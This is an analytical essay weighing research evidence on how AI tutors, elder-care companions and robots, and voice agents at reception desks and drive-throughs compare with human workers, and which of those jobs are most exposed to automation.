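Tutoring typically raises achievement much less than the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed in 1984. He put the effect of one-to-one tutoring at two standard deviations, or "two sigma", enough to lift an average pupil to the 98th percentile. Developers of teaching software have aimed at this figure ever since. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* cites a 2020 meta-analysis of randomised trials that found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil to the 64th percentile. None of the 96 studies in the meta-analysis found a two-sigma effect.

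Bloom relied on experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. After three weeks, tutored pupils were two standard deviations ahead of those in ordinary classes, but tutoring caused only part of the gap. The tutored pupils also got feedback and took further quizzes if they scored below 80 or 90 percent. A third group, taught as a class but with the same quizzes and feedback, finished about 1.1 standard deviations ahead of the ordinary classes, which leaves about 0.9 for the tutoring.

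The tests also covered only the new topic the pupils had just studied, either probability or map-making. A 1982 meta-analysis found that tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on narrow tests that researchers had written, but by only 0.27 on broad standardised tests. Many AI trials also use short tests on the material just taught, so the gains they report may be larger than broad tests would show.

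Some commercial tutoring barely works. Between 2008 and 2012, four large US school districts paid private companies $1,100 to $2,000 per pupil for about half an hour of tutoring a week. Only pupils in Chicago benefited, by an average of 0.06 standard deviations. An AI tutor that does "as well as a human" may therefore be very good or nearly useless, depending on which human tutors it is compared with.

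Good tutoring is also expensive. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil a year.

### AI tutors compared with people

The Harvard trial that drew the most attention compared an AI tutor with a class, not with a human tutor. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 physics undergraduates learned one topic from the AI tutor and another in a class where they worked on problems together and instructors gave feedback. The trial ran over two weeks. Oreopoulos and Low summarise the result as roughly twice the learning gain with the AI, on a test taken straight afterwards.

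KQED reports that Kestin had given the AI the same exercises and feedback notes he planned to use in class. The students were therefore getting his teaching one to one, and a human tutor with the same notes might also have produced better results than the class.

The LearnLM trial did include human tutors. It ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform showed a pre-written hint or opened a text chat. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats. In others, Google's LearnLM model drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

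On their second try at the same question, pupils answered correctly 91 percent of the time after chatting with a human tutor, 93 percent after chatting with LearnLM and 65 percent after reading a hint. A better test of learning was the first question in the next unit, which covered a new topic. Pupils got it right 66 percent of the time after LearnLM, 61 percent after a human tutor and 56 percent after a hint. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

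The tutors passed about three quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged. Of their changes, 44 percent adjusted the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor described the typical response as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 20 percent changed the tone, for instance to greet a pupil the tutor had helped before. Without the tutors' edits, some of these pupils might have quit. Because the platform presented every tutor as human, pupils thought they were talking to a person, so the trial can't show whether they would have tried as hard for a machine. Eedi's *Launched* describes a larger trial that has since begun.

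*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors working without supervision. The researchers paid 2,383 adults to take part of the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, before and after an hour of tutoring. Some had a human tutor on a video call, some typed to one of 13 AI tutors, and a control group watched unrelated videos.

The AI tutors as a group raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. They did 0.6 points worse than the human tutors, well within the 4-point margin the researchers had set for equivalence. The researchers found equivalence on the maths questions and on both parts combined, but couldn't establish it on the verbal part, where human tutors had the highest average.

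An hour with the cheapest AI tutor, the small open model Gemma 4 31B, cost 6.7 cents, while Northcutt and colleagues assume $75 for a human tutor. They calculate that Gemma was 918 times cheaper per point gained. But this attributes the whole improvement between the two tests to tutoring, and people who watched the videos improved too. An hour of practising GRE questions alone might also have helped as much, in which case neither kind of tutor was worth paying for, but the trial had no group that did this.

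Tutor CoPilot advises human tutors instead of replacing them. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied 783 tutors who taught maths by text chat to more than 1,000 pupils in the southern United States between March and May 2024. Tutors in one group could press a button to get suggested replies. Their pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the other tutors' pupils.

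Pupils of the lowest-rated tutors gained most, rising from 56 to 65 percent, about the same as pupils of better tutors who didn't have the tool. Similarly, the AI assistant in the study of call-centre agents helped beginners most. The tutoring tool is cheap, at about $20 per tutor a year, but the researchers estimate that using it for a full year would raise scores on a broad maths test by only 0.024 standard deviations.

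### When the chatbot does the homework

A pupil can get more answers right with AI and still learn less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising maths among nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without ChatGPT.

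A third group had a version that gave hints but withheld the answers. These pupils solved 127 percent more practice problems, and most of the harm disappeared. But solving more problems didn't improve their exam results either, so a company that advertises how many problems its pupils solve isn't showing that they learned more.

University students have done better with an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

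The two results are easier to reconcile given what students asked the AI to do. Most of the undergraduates who used AI had it explain things. About 9 percent mainly had it do the work, and a week later their essays were no better than those of students who had worked without AI. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the students chose how to use the AI, but it fits the result from Turkey.

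Teachers may be able to steer students towards better uses of AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the tools raised students' scores on supervised exams.

### Do pupils keep using it?

In the trials where AI matched human tutors, attendance was not a problem because Northcutt and colleagues paid their participants and Eedi's chats opened automatically during maths lessons. Outside these trials, most pupils would have an AI tutor on a screen and could choose whether to use it.

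Three studies published in 2026 measured that choice. For *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues gave an AI reading tutor to young children in two US school districts. *Not All Students Engage Alike* covers 11,406 university students. Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, in Tennessee. The figures for young children cover only those who worked without a human helper.

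| Learners | Tried the AI tutor | How much they used it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–5, after school | 61% | 2.2 minutes a week on average | Robinson and colleagues |
| Grades 1–3, in school | 53% | 5.2 minutes a week on average | Robinson and colleagues |
| Grades 6–8, maths support sessions | 96% | Typical pupil sent messages on a third of practice days | Oreopoulos and Low |
| University students | 61% | Median of five sessions among those who tried it | *Not All Students Engage Alike* |

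The reading tutor's supplier recommends at least 30 minutes a week. At the universities, the number of users peaked early in the semester and then fell, while those who stayed used the tutor more and more. The young children who used the tutor tended to be better readers already.

The Tennessee trial is the most informative because it lasted two school years. Oreopoulos and Low randomly selected grades within 18 middle schools, and weaker pupils in those grades were to use Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away, in their daily maths support sessions. Pupils in the other grades continued with what they already had, often other software. The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by an estimated 0.14 for pupils who took part for the whole second year.

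Those gains are similar to what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without an AI tutor, so Khanmigo may have added little or nothing. The typical pupil used Khanmigo in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they got an answer wrong. Of the messages pupils sent it, 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

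Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, has accepted much of this. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told Chalkbeat, in an article that WSB-TV republished. K-12 Dive reported that the number of school pupils using Khanmigo had grown from 40,000 to 700,000 in a year, but Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* says that only about 15 percent of students with access engage with it. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan partly blames a design that relied on pupils to ask for help, and Khan Academy has rebuilt the product so that the tutor steps in during practice.

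This may not be enough. In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and pupils' use of it didn't detectably change. In a smaller experiment in the same district, according to Chalkbeat, the chatbot appeared unasked and pupils couldn't move on until they had the right answer. They worked more slowly but more accurately, and did slightly better on a quiz a week later, though the estimate of that gain is too imprecise to rely on.

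### Does an adult in the room help?

If human tutors supply motivation, then adding a person who only motivates should make the AI tutor effective. Robinson and colleagues tested almost this by randomly assigning some of the children to a human helper, who met them in groups of two to five. The helper checked in with them, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but didn't teach reading.

The children with a helper used the AI tutor more, even though the helper's check-ins took up about half of each session. They read 71 percent more stories a week in one district and 80 percent more in the other. But the helpers added only one minute of use a week in the first district and about four in the second, and reading scores didn't improve in either. The experiment shows that a person can raise children's effort, but the children used the AI tutor too little to test whether more effort with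 it would raise reading scores.

The larger gains come from programmes in which a teacher ran the lesson and used the AI as part of it. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from a six-week after-school English programme in Nigeria. ICTworks reports that about 800 students attended, and that teachers opened each session with a suggested prompt, helped students during it and led a discussion at the end. The comparison group had no such classes, so some of the gain may have come from six weeks of extra English with a teacher.

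Google's trial in Sierra Leone had similar results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a gain of 0.258 standard deviations in maths among 1,763 pupils over eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons and walked round the room while pupils worked with Gemini, Google's AI model. Of the pupils, 69 percent met the target for use, and those who were already good at maths gained most. Google makes the product and published the result, so an independent replication would be valuable.

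The Tennessee sessions also had a teacher in the room, so an adult's presence alone can't explain these results. The results may differ because the African teachers built their lessons around the AI, while pupils in Tennessee chose whether to ask it for help. Differences between the countries could matter just as much. An experiment could settle whether the teacher's role matters by giving two groups the same AI tutor for a full term and having a teacher lead the sessions in only one of them.

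### Which tutors are most exposed

Adult test preparation is probably the most exposed kind of tutoring. Learners have an exam date and a target score, so they are already motivated. StudentBench tested nearly this service, and ten hours of tutoring cost $750 with a human at $75 an hour and 67 cents with Gemma. Human tutors may keep some clients who want help with verbal questions or who know they won't study unless somebody is waiting for them.

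Online homework help is just as exposed, because many students just want the answer and a free chatbot supplies it. The Turkish result suggests that they may learn less this way, but companies that sell homework help still lose them as customers. Chegg, one of the best-known, announced in October 2025 that it would cut 45 percent of its staff, and blamed AI and a loss of visitors from Google. Most of those employees weren't tutors, so the cut is better evidence of what happened to the business than to tutors' work.

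Language teachers face competition mainly for conversation practice. At the 6.3 cents a minute in OpenAI's example, an hour of talk with a voice agent costs less than $4, and learners can repeat the same mistake without trying a teacher's patience. Practice with a voice agent can also help students participate in class. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 759 business students prepared for some classes by talking to a voice agent. After two such sessions, they spoke up about 31 percent more often in each later class. Teachers who run group discussions might therefore gain from AI, while those who sell half-hour video chats lose work to it. Teachers of small children are safer for now because voice agents still have trouble understanding young speakers.

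School tutoring is the hardest kind to automate because the adult also has to get children to the session, keep them working and look after them. But schools may need fewer adults per pupil. 82 percent of Eedi's tutors said the most useful thing about LearnLM was being able to support several students at once. If a tutor can supervise three chats instead of one, a school can serve the same pupils with a third of the tutor hours, or three times as many pupils with the same hours. Many schools ration tutoring because of its price, so some would probably choose to serve more pupils and keep their tutors.

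The bigger threat to tutors in schools may come from cheap software that is only moderately good. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per pupil a year. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the software delivers about 40 times as much improvement per dollar. A district short of money might well buy it for everyone and drop the tutors, even though a pupil who is far behind needs the larger gain from human tutoring and can't get it by using the software 40 times as much.

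Official statistics would be slow to show any of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' nearly flat projection for tutors covers all these kinds of work together. Most tutors work part time, so companies can cut their hours without reducing the number counted as employed.

Pay could also fall for tutors who keep their hours, as Autor and Thompson's model predicts when a machine takes over the expert part of a job. With Tutor CoPilot, weak tutors already do roughly as well as good ones. If the AI does all of the teaching, the adult needs patience and authority but not much mathematics, and a school can hire someone like that for less. In one of Robinson and colleagues' two districts, the helpers were middle-school pupils with a free period.

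## Elder care

Looking after people is part of a school tutor's job but most of an elder care worker's. AI agents can already chat with old people, remind them to take their pills and phone to ask how they slept, but they can't wash them. How many care workers they could replace depends on how much of the working day goes to physical tasks and how soon robots can do them.

### How care workers spend their time

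*The work pattern of personal care workers in two Australian nursing homes* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2012) timed care workers' activities over 173 hours. Direct care, such as washing, feeding and moving residents, took 31 percent of the time. Supporting work, such as making beds and setting up equipment, took 18 percent, breaks took 15 percent and paperwork took 3 percent. The workers were also talking for 59 percent of the time.

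Workers did nearly two thirds of this talking during other tasks, so the total amount of talk overstates how exposed the job is to voice agents. Other activities fill about 79 percent of the day, which leaves 21 percent for talk alone. If a voice agent chatted with a resident while a worker washed her, the worker would finish no sooner and might take longer, because workers use talk to explain what they are doing and get the resident to cooperate.

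In an eight-hour shift, workers spent about two hours talking with residents and roughly two to three hours passing on information about them to other staff. Better software could shorten some of the exchanges between staff. A program that wrote all of a worker's notes would free only about 15 minutes a shift.

*Time in Care for Older People Living in Nursing Homes* breaks down in more detail the time that staff at one home spent directly with residents between 6:45 a.m. and 9:15 p.m. The shares below are estimates based on how many times staff recorded each activity and its average length in whole minutes.

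| Activity | Times recorded | Share of time with residents |
|---|---|---|
| Washing and hygiene | 276 | 28% |
| Meals | 155 | 22% |
| Toilet visits | 244 | 16% |
| Medicines | 241 | 12% |
| Transport | 252 | 8% |
| Observation | 169 | 5% |
| Social activity | 37 | 4% |
| Cognitive care | 49 | 2% |
| Other, including wounds and injections | 35 | 3% |

Washing, meals, toilet visits and transport account for about three quarters of this time, and usually have to be done in person. Observation, social activity and cognitive care, which sensors and voice agents could most easily take over, account for about 11 percent. Reminders might save some of the time spent on medicines, but not for residents who can't open the packet or hold the glass.

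Home care aides may spend more of their time on reminders and company than nursing-home aides do, because their clients are often less frail and the aide may be the only visitor of the day. An aide who visits only to check that a client has eaten and taken his pills is much more exposed to automation than one who gets him out of bed.

### AI companions and care calls

ElliQ is a talking desktop robot with a screen, designed for Americans over 65. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* describes it as a consumer device, not a medical one, that offers company, entertainment, reminders and contact with family. Unlike an ordinary voice assistant, it starts conversations itself.

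Health care organisations in the United States and Canada have offered the companion robot ElliQ to older people through 15 programmes since 2022, according to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*. Of 173 people who used it for 30 days, 80 percent agreed that they felt less lonely with it. Some users were annoyed when it spoke first, and people in other studies found this intrusive or patronising.

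The 80 percent figure is weak evidence that ElliQ reduces loneliness. There was no comparison group, and people who accepted a robot may be reluctant to say it didn't help. Loneliness can also change for unrelated reasons, such as better weather or more frequent calls from a daughter.

South Korea uses AI for care calls on a larger scale. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* describes CLOVA CareCall, a service in which a worker at a public institution registers an old person who lives alone, and the AI then phones regularly, asks about health and safety, and sends the worker a report. The service began in March 2020 to check people for COVID-19 fevers. It added a large language model in November 2021 and the ability to recall earlier conversations in August 2022. By March 2025, 140 institutions were using it to call about 30,000 people.

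An AI agent that makes the calls automates the routine part of a welfare check. Staff read its reports and decide who needs a visit, instead of making every call themselves. One worker can then keep track of far more people than she could phone, although someone still has to visit when a person stops answering.

*Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* tested a similar combination of automated calls and an AI speaker in rural South Korea. Almost everyone answered the calls, and the older adults' depression, anxiety and quality of life improved. This study also had no comparison group, so those improvements may have had other causes. Their carers' reported burden hardly changed, falling from 17.1 to 16.2 points, which could be chance. It was low to begin with, so there was little room for improvement.

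### What happens with a comparison group

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026), a review, pooled changes in older people without dementia from before to after they used robots, chatbots or voice assistants. Loneliness fell by about a third of a standard deviation and depression by nearly half of one. None of the studies had assessors who were unaware of what the participants had received.

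*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) covers eight trials, all randomised, with 611 participants in total. Depression fell by a quarter of a standard deviation more among people who used the agents than in the comparison groups, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to being less depressed than about 60% of it. The review found no clear effect on loneliness, which only three of the trials measured. Their results differed so much that the pooled estimate is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large harm.

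The difference between the reviews suggests that some of the improvement in loneliness would have happened anyway, though the reviews cover different studies. The randomised trials are too small to rule out a useful effect.

Both reviews mainly cover older technology. Satake and colleagues found only one study of an agent that used a large language model, and it didn't report the figures they needed to include it in their estimates. Most of Gou and colleagues' trials tested robots or memory training. One tested a voice assistant with 50 people who lived alone and had chronic pain. But *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* notes that both groups used the assistant twice a day, one of them with an enhanced routine. The trial therefore compares the two routines and can't show whether having the assistant was better than having nothing. A current voice agent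 might well be better company than any of these systems, but it would have to be tested in a separate trial.

Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, moves, blinks and makes noises when someone strokes it or speaks to it, but it doesn't hold a conversation. Care homes use it mostly for people with dementia. In a small 2013 trial described in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, 17 residents spent time with Paro while 17 others did crafts, watched films or played bingo. The Paro group became slightly less lonely and depressed, but its quality of life was no better. The residents touched Paro and talked to it more than they did with a dog that lived at the home. Two studies covered by *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* found signs that residents with Paro needed less medication for symptoms such as anxiety.

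Staff usually sit with residents while they use Paro, which takes up working time. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, tested the robot in Japanese group homes with as little staff involvement as possible. Staff put it on a table, announced it and took it away an hour later. In homes that did this three times a week, the burden on care workers fell by 3.3 points more than in homes that did it once a week. Residents' symptoms also improved more, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

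The trial leaves a lot of doubt. It had no group without Paro, and the pandemic ended it early, with 85 people from six homes. The care workers who scored the residents must have known how often the robot came, and one of the researchers works at the institute that developed it. Inoue and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which residents with Paro were calmer and more engaged whether or not it was switched on. If that is right, much of the benefit may come from holding something soft, which a good stuffed toy would provide for less money.

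### Calls from people

The evidence for human callers is better, although their results also vary. In the summer of 2020, Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues randomly assigned 240 clients of a Texas meal delivery charity to four weeks of phone calls or to none (*Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, 2021). The 16 callers were aged 17 to 23 and had about two hours of training. They were supposed to listen and ask about whatever the other person brought up, usually for less than ten minutes.

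Over four weeks, the average score on a loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 9 fell from 6.5 to 5.2 among people who got calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who didn't. A second loneliness scale showed no clear difference between the groups. Depression and anxiety also fell among people who got calls. The comparison group hardly changed, so the passing of time alone doesn't explain the improvement.

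Human callers in the Texas trial reduced depression by about 0.3 standard deviations, close to the 0.25 in Gou and colleagues' review of machines. The advantage of human callers is therefore less certain than it may seem. But the similarity doesn't prove that AI callers are nearly as good, because the trial took place in a pandemic, when any call may have been especially welcome. To measure the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign lonely people to human or AI callers, with the same schedule and instructions to listen.

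Cost isn't a strong reason to prefer a voice agent for these calls. The callers each received $200, or about $27 per person called. The average participant was due about 17 calls. At ten minutes per call, a voice agent charging 6.3 cents a minute would cost about $11, and a home care aide earning the median wage would cost about $49. Excluding recruitment, supervision and software, even the most expensive option costs less than $50 per person a month.

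Finding reliable callers may be the bigger problem. *Using information and communication technology learnings to alleviate social isolation* describes an earlier trial in which volunteers were to phone older people for 20 minutes a week. Loneliness didn't fall, but so many volunteers dropped out that many participants never got regular calls. Calls made by a voice agent wouldn't depend on volunteers staying with the program.

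The content of the calls also seems to matter. *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of call to 1,151 lonely, poor older people in Hong Kong. Retired volunteers either chatted, taught mindfulness or helped people plan rewarding activities. Over 12 months, people in either structured programme were about 0.7 points less lonely on a 20-to-80 scale than those who got friendly chats. That difference is very small, and 61 percent of participants had dropped out by then. But if the structure is what helps, a voice agent could follow the same programmes.

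Human callers can also benefit from the calls, and that benefit would be lost if an AI made them instead. In *Evaluating a Phone-Based Support Program to Address Loneliness* (Perissinotto, Kotwal and colleagues, 2022), 77 percent of staff and volunteers said they felt more connected themselves. The Hong Kong volunteers had been lonely too.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has tried harder than most countries to automate the physical side of care. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) found that 26 percent of the 857 Japanese nursing homes it studied had at least one robot in 2017. The most common kind, in 15 percent of homes, monitors residents and alerts staff when someone falls or gets out of bed. About 8 percent of homes had machines that help workers lift people, and 3 percent had robots for communication.

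Eggleston and colleagues used differences in subsidies between Japan's prefectures to estimate how robots affect nursing home staffing. Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because larger homes buy more robots, and homes that can't find staff may too. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots per home and others few or none, so a home's location affected how likely it was to have robots. If the subsidies affected staffing only through the robots, the differences in staffing between prefectures show the robots' effect.

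By this method, robots led homes to employ 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses. All the increase was among staff on non-regular contracts, which are often part-time or temporary and carry fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff, though the fall in actual turnover wasn't statistically significant.

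The survey didn't record hours, so more workers may not mean more work. A home that replaces six full-time workers with twelve half-time ones has six more employees but the same total hours. The title of Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* overstates the evidence on jobs. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the method, since a direct comparison shows only 3 to 8 percent more staff in homes with robots. Eggleston and colleagues think this estimate is too low because homes with a staff shortage are more likely to buy robots.

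Conditions in Japan would have discouraged staff cuts anyway. Care homes there have far more vacancies than applicants, the law requires at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and all the homes in the study were non-profit. A for-profit chain with plenty of applicants might use the same machines to employ fewer people.

In a second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) followed nursing homes between 2020 and 2022. They found that homes which adopted robots had more staff and kept them longer, and that workers shifted towards "human touch" tasks. Residents had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. But in a brief on the same research, Lee and colleagues report more falls in homes with robots that help residents move around. These are correlations, and well-managed homes may be more likely to buy robots and also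 give better care.

Workers seem less enthusiastic about monitoring robots than their managers are. In a 2020 survey by Eggleston and colleagues, 72 percent of managers agreed that the robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey, 42 percent of workers who had used them said that the robots reduced their psychological burden.

### Robots that made more work

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried out Paro, the humanoid robot Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug. In an interview with Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, Wright says the care workers rejected Hug, perhaps more than either of the others, even though over 80 percent of them had back pain. They wanted to care for people with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage".

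The robots also created unplanned work. Ross Clennett (2024) quotes Wright's conclusion that "the machines failed to save labor". Staff had to move them, clean them, start them up, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them in use and put them away. The care home accepted other technology. It used tablets for its records and later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job the staff disliked.

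Wright's account conflicts less with the staffing studies than it first appears to, because Wright studied one home and three conspicuous robots, while the most common robots in the 2017 survey were monitoring systems, which need much less handling. Robots that create work could explain some of the extra staff in Eggleston and colleagues' results. However, retention also improved, which is evidence against that explanation, because workers would be unlikely to be more willing to stay if the robots had only added to their workload.

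The Australian timings show why a lifting machine saves less time than expected. At one of the two homes, workers spent 29 minutes of each shift moving residents in and out of beds and chairs, and 38 minutes setting up equipment such as slings and shower chairs. More than two thirds of all their activities lasted under a minute, so a machine that does a single task well saves much less time if a worker has to fetch it each time.

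A robot that could walk to the bed, lift a person and help her dress would avoid this problem, and bodily presence would no longer require a human worker. Robots have not reached that point. In September 2025, Tong (2025) judged in *Robots and the future of elderly care* that humanoids such as Japan's AIREC were learning complex tasks but weren't yet practical or cost-effective. In the spring of 2026, a columnist for the Taipei Times (2026) watched Pepper lead an exercise class in a Japanese care home while a human handler did the same movements beside it. SoftBank has stopped making Pepper, so this example is weak evidence about newer machines.

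Eggleston and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that recent advances had brought care robots closer to being reliable and cheap enough for wide use. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies are expanding the market with cheaper, mass-produced models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 18 percent growth in aides' jobs over the period ending in 2035, but by then robots could do more of the physical work that now protects care jobs from automation. A robot that handles frail people still has to be far more reliable than one that moves boxes, because dropping someone once could kill them.

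### When the alternative is nobody

Supporters of AI companions argue that critics should compare them with having no company, because many old people have no visitors. A voice agent may be worse company than a kind visitor but still better than speaking to nobody all day. In many countries more than a fifth of older people live alone, and Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

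The argument that AI company is better than none is strong where older people would otherwise have nobody. It doesn't require AI to match people, and the small fall in depression in the randomised trials supports it, though the result for loneliness is unclear. But whether people have nobody depends partly on funding. In Texas, 16 students with two hours of training kept 120 people company by phone for a month at very little cost. If a city could pay for such calls and chooses not to, its AI service should be compared with those calls as well as with no company.

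The machine may also reduce the human care an older person would otherwise get. A council that now sends an aide twice a week might send her once if a voice agent phones every day, and a son might visit less because his mother has the agent to talk to. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *A QUALITATIVE STUDY ON THE EXPERIENCE OF SMART CARE TECHNOLOGY UTILIZATION*, note that evaluations of Korean pilot projects have concentrated on emergency rescues and on the money saved by replacing care staff, which makes cuts to visits a realistic worry. But *Finding ikigai* points out that designers can make robots encourage human contact, as ElliQ does when it suggests getting in touch with family.

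Research could settle which happens more often, but so far researchers have mostly studied other questions. None of the 17 studies in Satake and colleagues' review used a validated measure of social isolation, meaning how much contact people actually have. A trial that counted visits and calls from relatives and care workers for a year would be more useful than another survey of whether users like the device.

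A separate objection, mainly concerning people with dementia, is deception. Someone who believes that Paro is a live animal, or that a voice agent is her niece, is comforted by a false belief. One reply is that the comfort is real, and that relatives and nurses often go along with harmless mistakes to avoid distressing people. This is more convincing for Paro than for a voice agent. A person who thinks the seal is alive may worry about feeding it, but one who thinks her niece phones every evening may tell the agent things meant only for her niece, or stop asking why her niece never comes. People with advanced dementia also often can't consent. In the Japanese Paro trial, relatives or guardians gave consent, and the researchers asked the residents where they could.

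The main safety objection is that care workers notice illness while doing other tasks. An aide who helps a man wash may see a bruise, a sore on his heel or trousers that have become too big for him. In the nursing home described earlier, staff spent only 5 percent of their time with residents on observation as a separate activity, but they can also observe during every wash and meal. If an agency replaces a visit meant only for giving pills with a reminder call, it also loses this chance to notice illness, and its records may not show the loss.

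Callers can notice some problems without seeing the person. The Texas students passed on 34 concerns about things such as safety, food and money, and one case went to state services. CareCall's reports serve a similar purpose. A voice agent that phones daily could learn of a fever or a missed meal sooner than an aide who comes once a week. But the agent would rely on what the person says, and old people who are confused or afraid of being sent to a nursing home often say that they are fine. Daily calls probably make people safer if they are added to a weekly visit, but probably not if they replace a daily one.

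## Reception desks, order counters and restaurant service

Receptionists, hotel clerks and cashiers meet customers in person, as care workers do, but much less of their work is physical. Employers mostly automate it by changing how they serve customers. Voice agents answer phone calls, customers check in on an app or at a touchscreen kiosk, and one person on a video link can cover the front desks of several branches.

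### Phones, front desks and a robot hotel

Phone calls are the easiest part of a receptionist's job to hand to an AI agent. In Artificial Analysis's tests, voice agents complete about nine in ten simple tasks. Callers to small clinics often get an engaged tone at busy times, so an agent that fails on one call in ten may still be an improvement.

But a small firm may have nobody ready to take over when the agent fails. *Who's taking your fast-food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Alex Susskind, who studies restaurants at Cornell University, phoned a local pizzeria to order one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain cheese. The AI assistant kept insisting that he wanted two pizzas, and he couldn't easily reach a person, so he went to the restaurant. Employees explained that the system had a bug, which the restaurant later fixed. Most customers would probably have ordered elsewhere,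 and the pizzeria might never have learned why it lost them.

Japan's Henn na Hotel opened near Nagasaki in 2015 with robots at the front desk, including a mechanical dinosaur, but they automated only part of the service. Human staff still had to photocopy foreign guests' passports, and the robot porters could reach only about two dozen of the hotel's more than 100 rooms. A talking doll in the bedrooms woke guests because it mistook snoring for a request. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2019 that the hotel had removed more than half of its 243 robots.

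A hotel that sends digital keys to guests' phones doesn't need a robot receptionist and can do without most of its front desk. An avatar receptionist has no motors to break down, but it too adds little for a guest who only wants a key. Hotels still need someone who can decide whether to let in a guest who has lost her passport.

### Drive-throughs

Drive-throughs should be easier to automate than front desks because customers already order through a loudspeaker, but the first big attempt failed. McDonald's began testing an automated order taker with IBM in 2021, put it in more than 100 US restaurants and shut it down in July 2024. Customers had posted videos of it adding unwanted nuggets, putting ketchup and butter with ice cream, and picking up orders from other cars, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. It also reportedly had trouble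 with accents. McDonald's declined to comment on its accuracy.

The best independent figures on newer systems come from Intouch Insight, a company whose testers visit restaurants posing as customers. In summer 2025 and again in summer 2026, they made 120 visits to drive-throughs with voice AI, 40 at each of three chains. The table combines Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) and *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026). The last column shows the average for the 13 chains in the main 2026 study.

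| | AI sites, 2025 | AI sites, 2026 | Main study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished the order, when it took at least part of it | 77% | 84% | — |
| Customer got the right order | 82.5% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Customer had to repeat something | 34% | nearly 30% | — |
| Customer was offered something extra | 71% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| Customer was satisfied | 97% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The AI took no part of the order on 28 of the 120 visits in 2026 and completed the order on 77, or 64 percent of all visits. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites a figure of 40 percent from QSR Magazine for the same three chains, but Intouch Insight's own counts seem more reliable.

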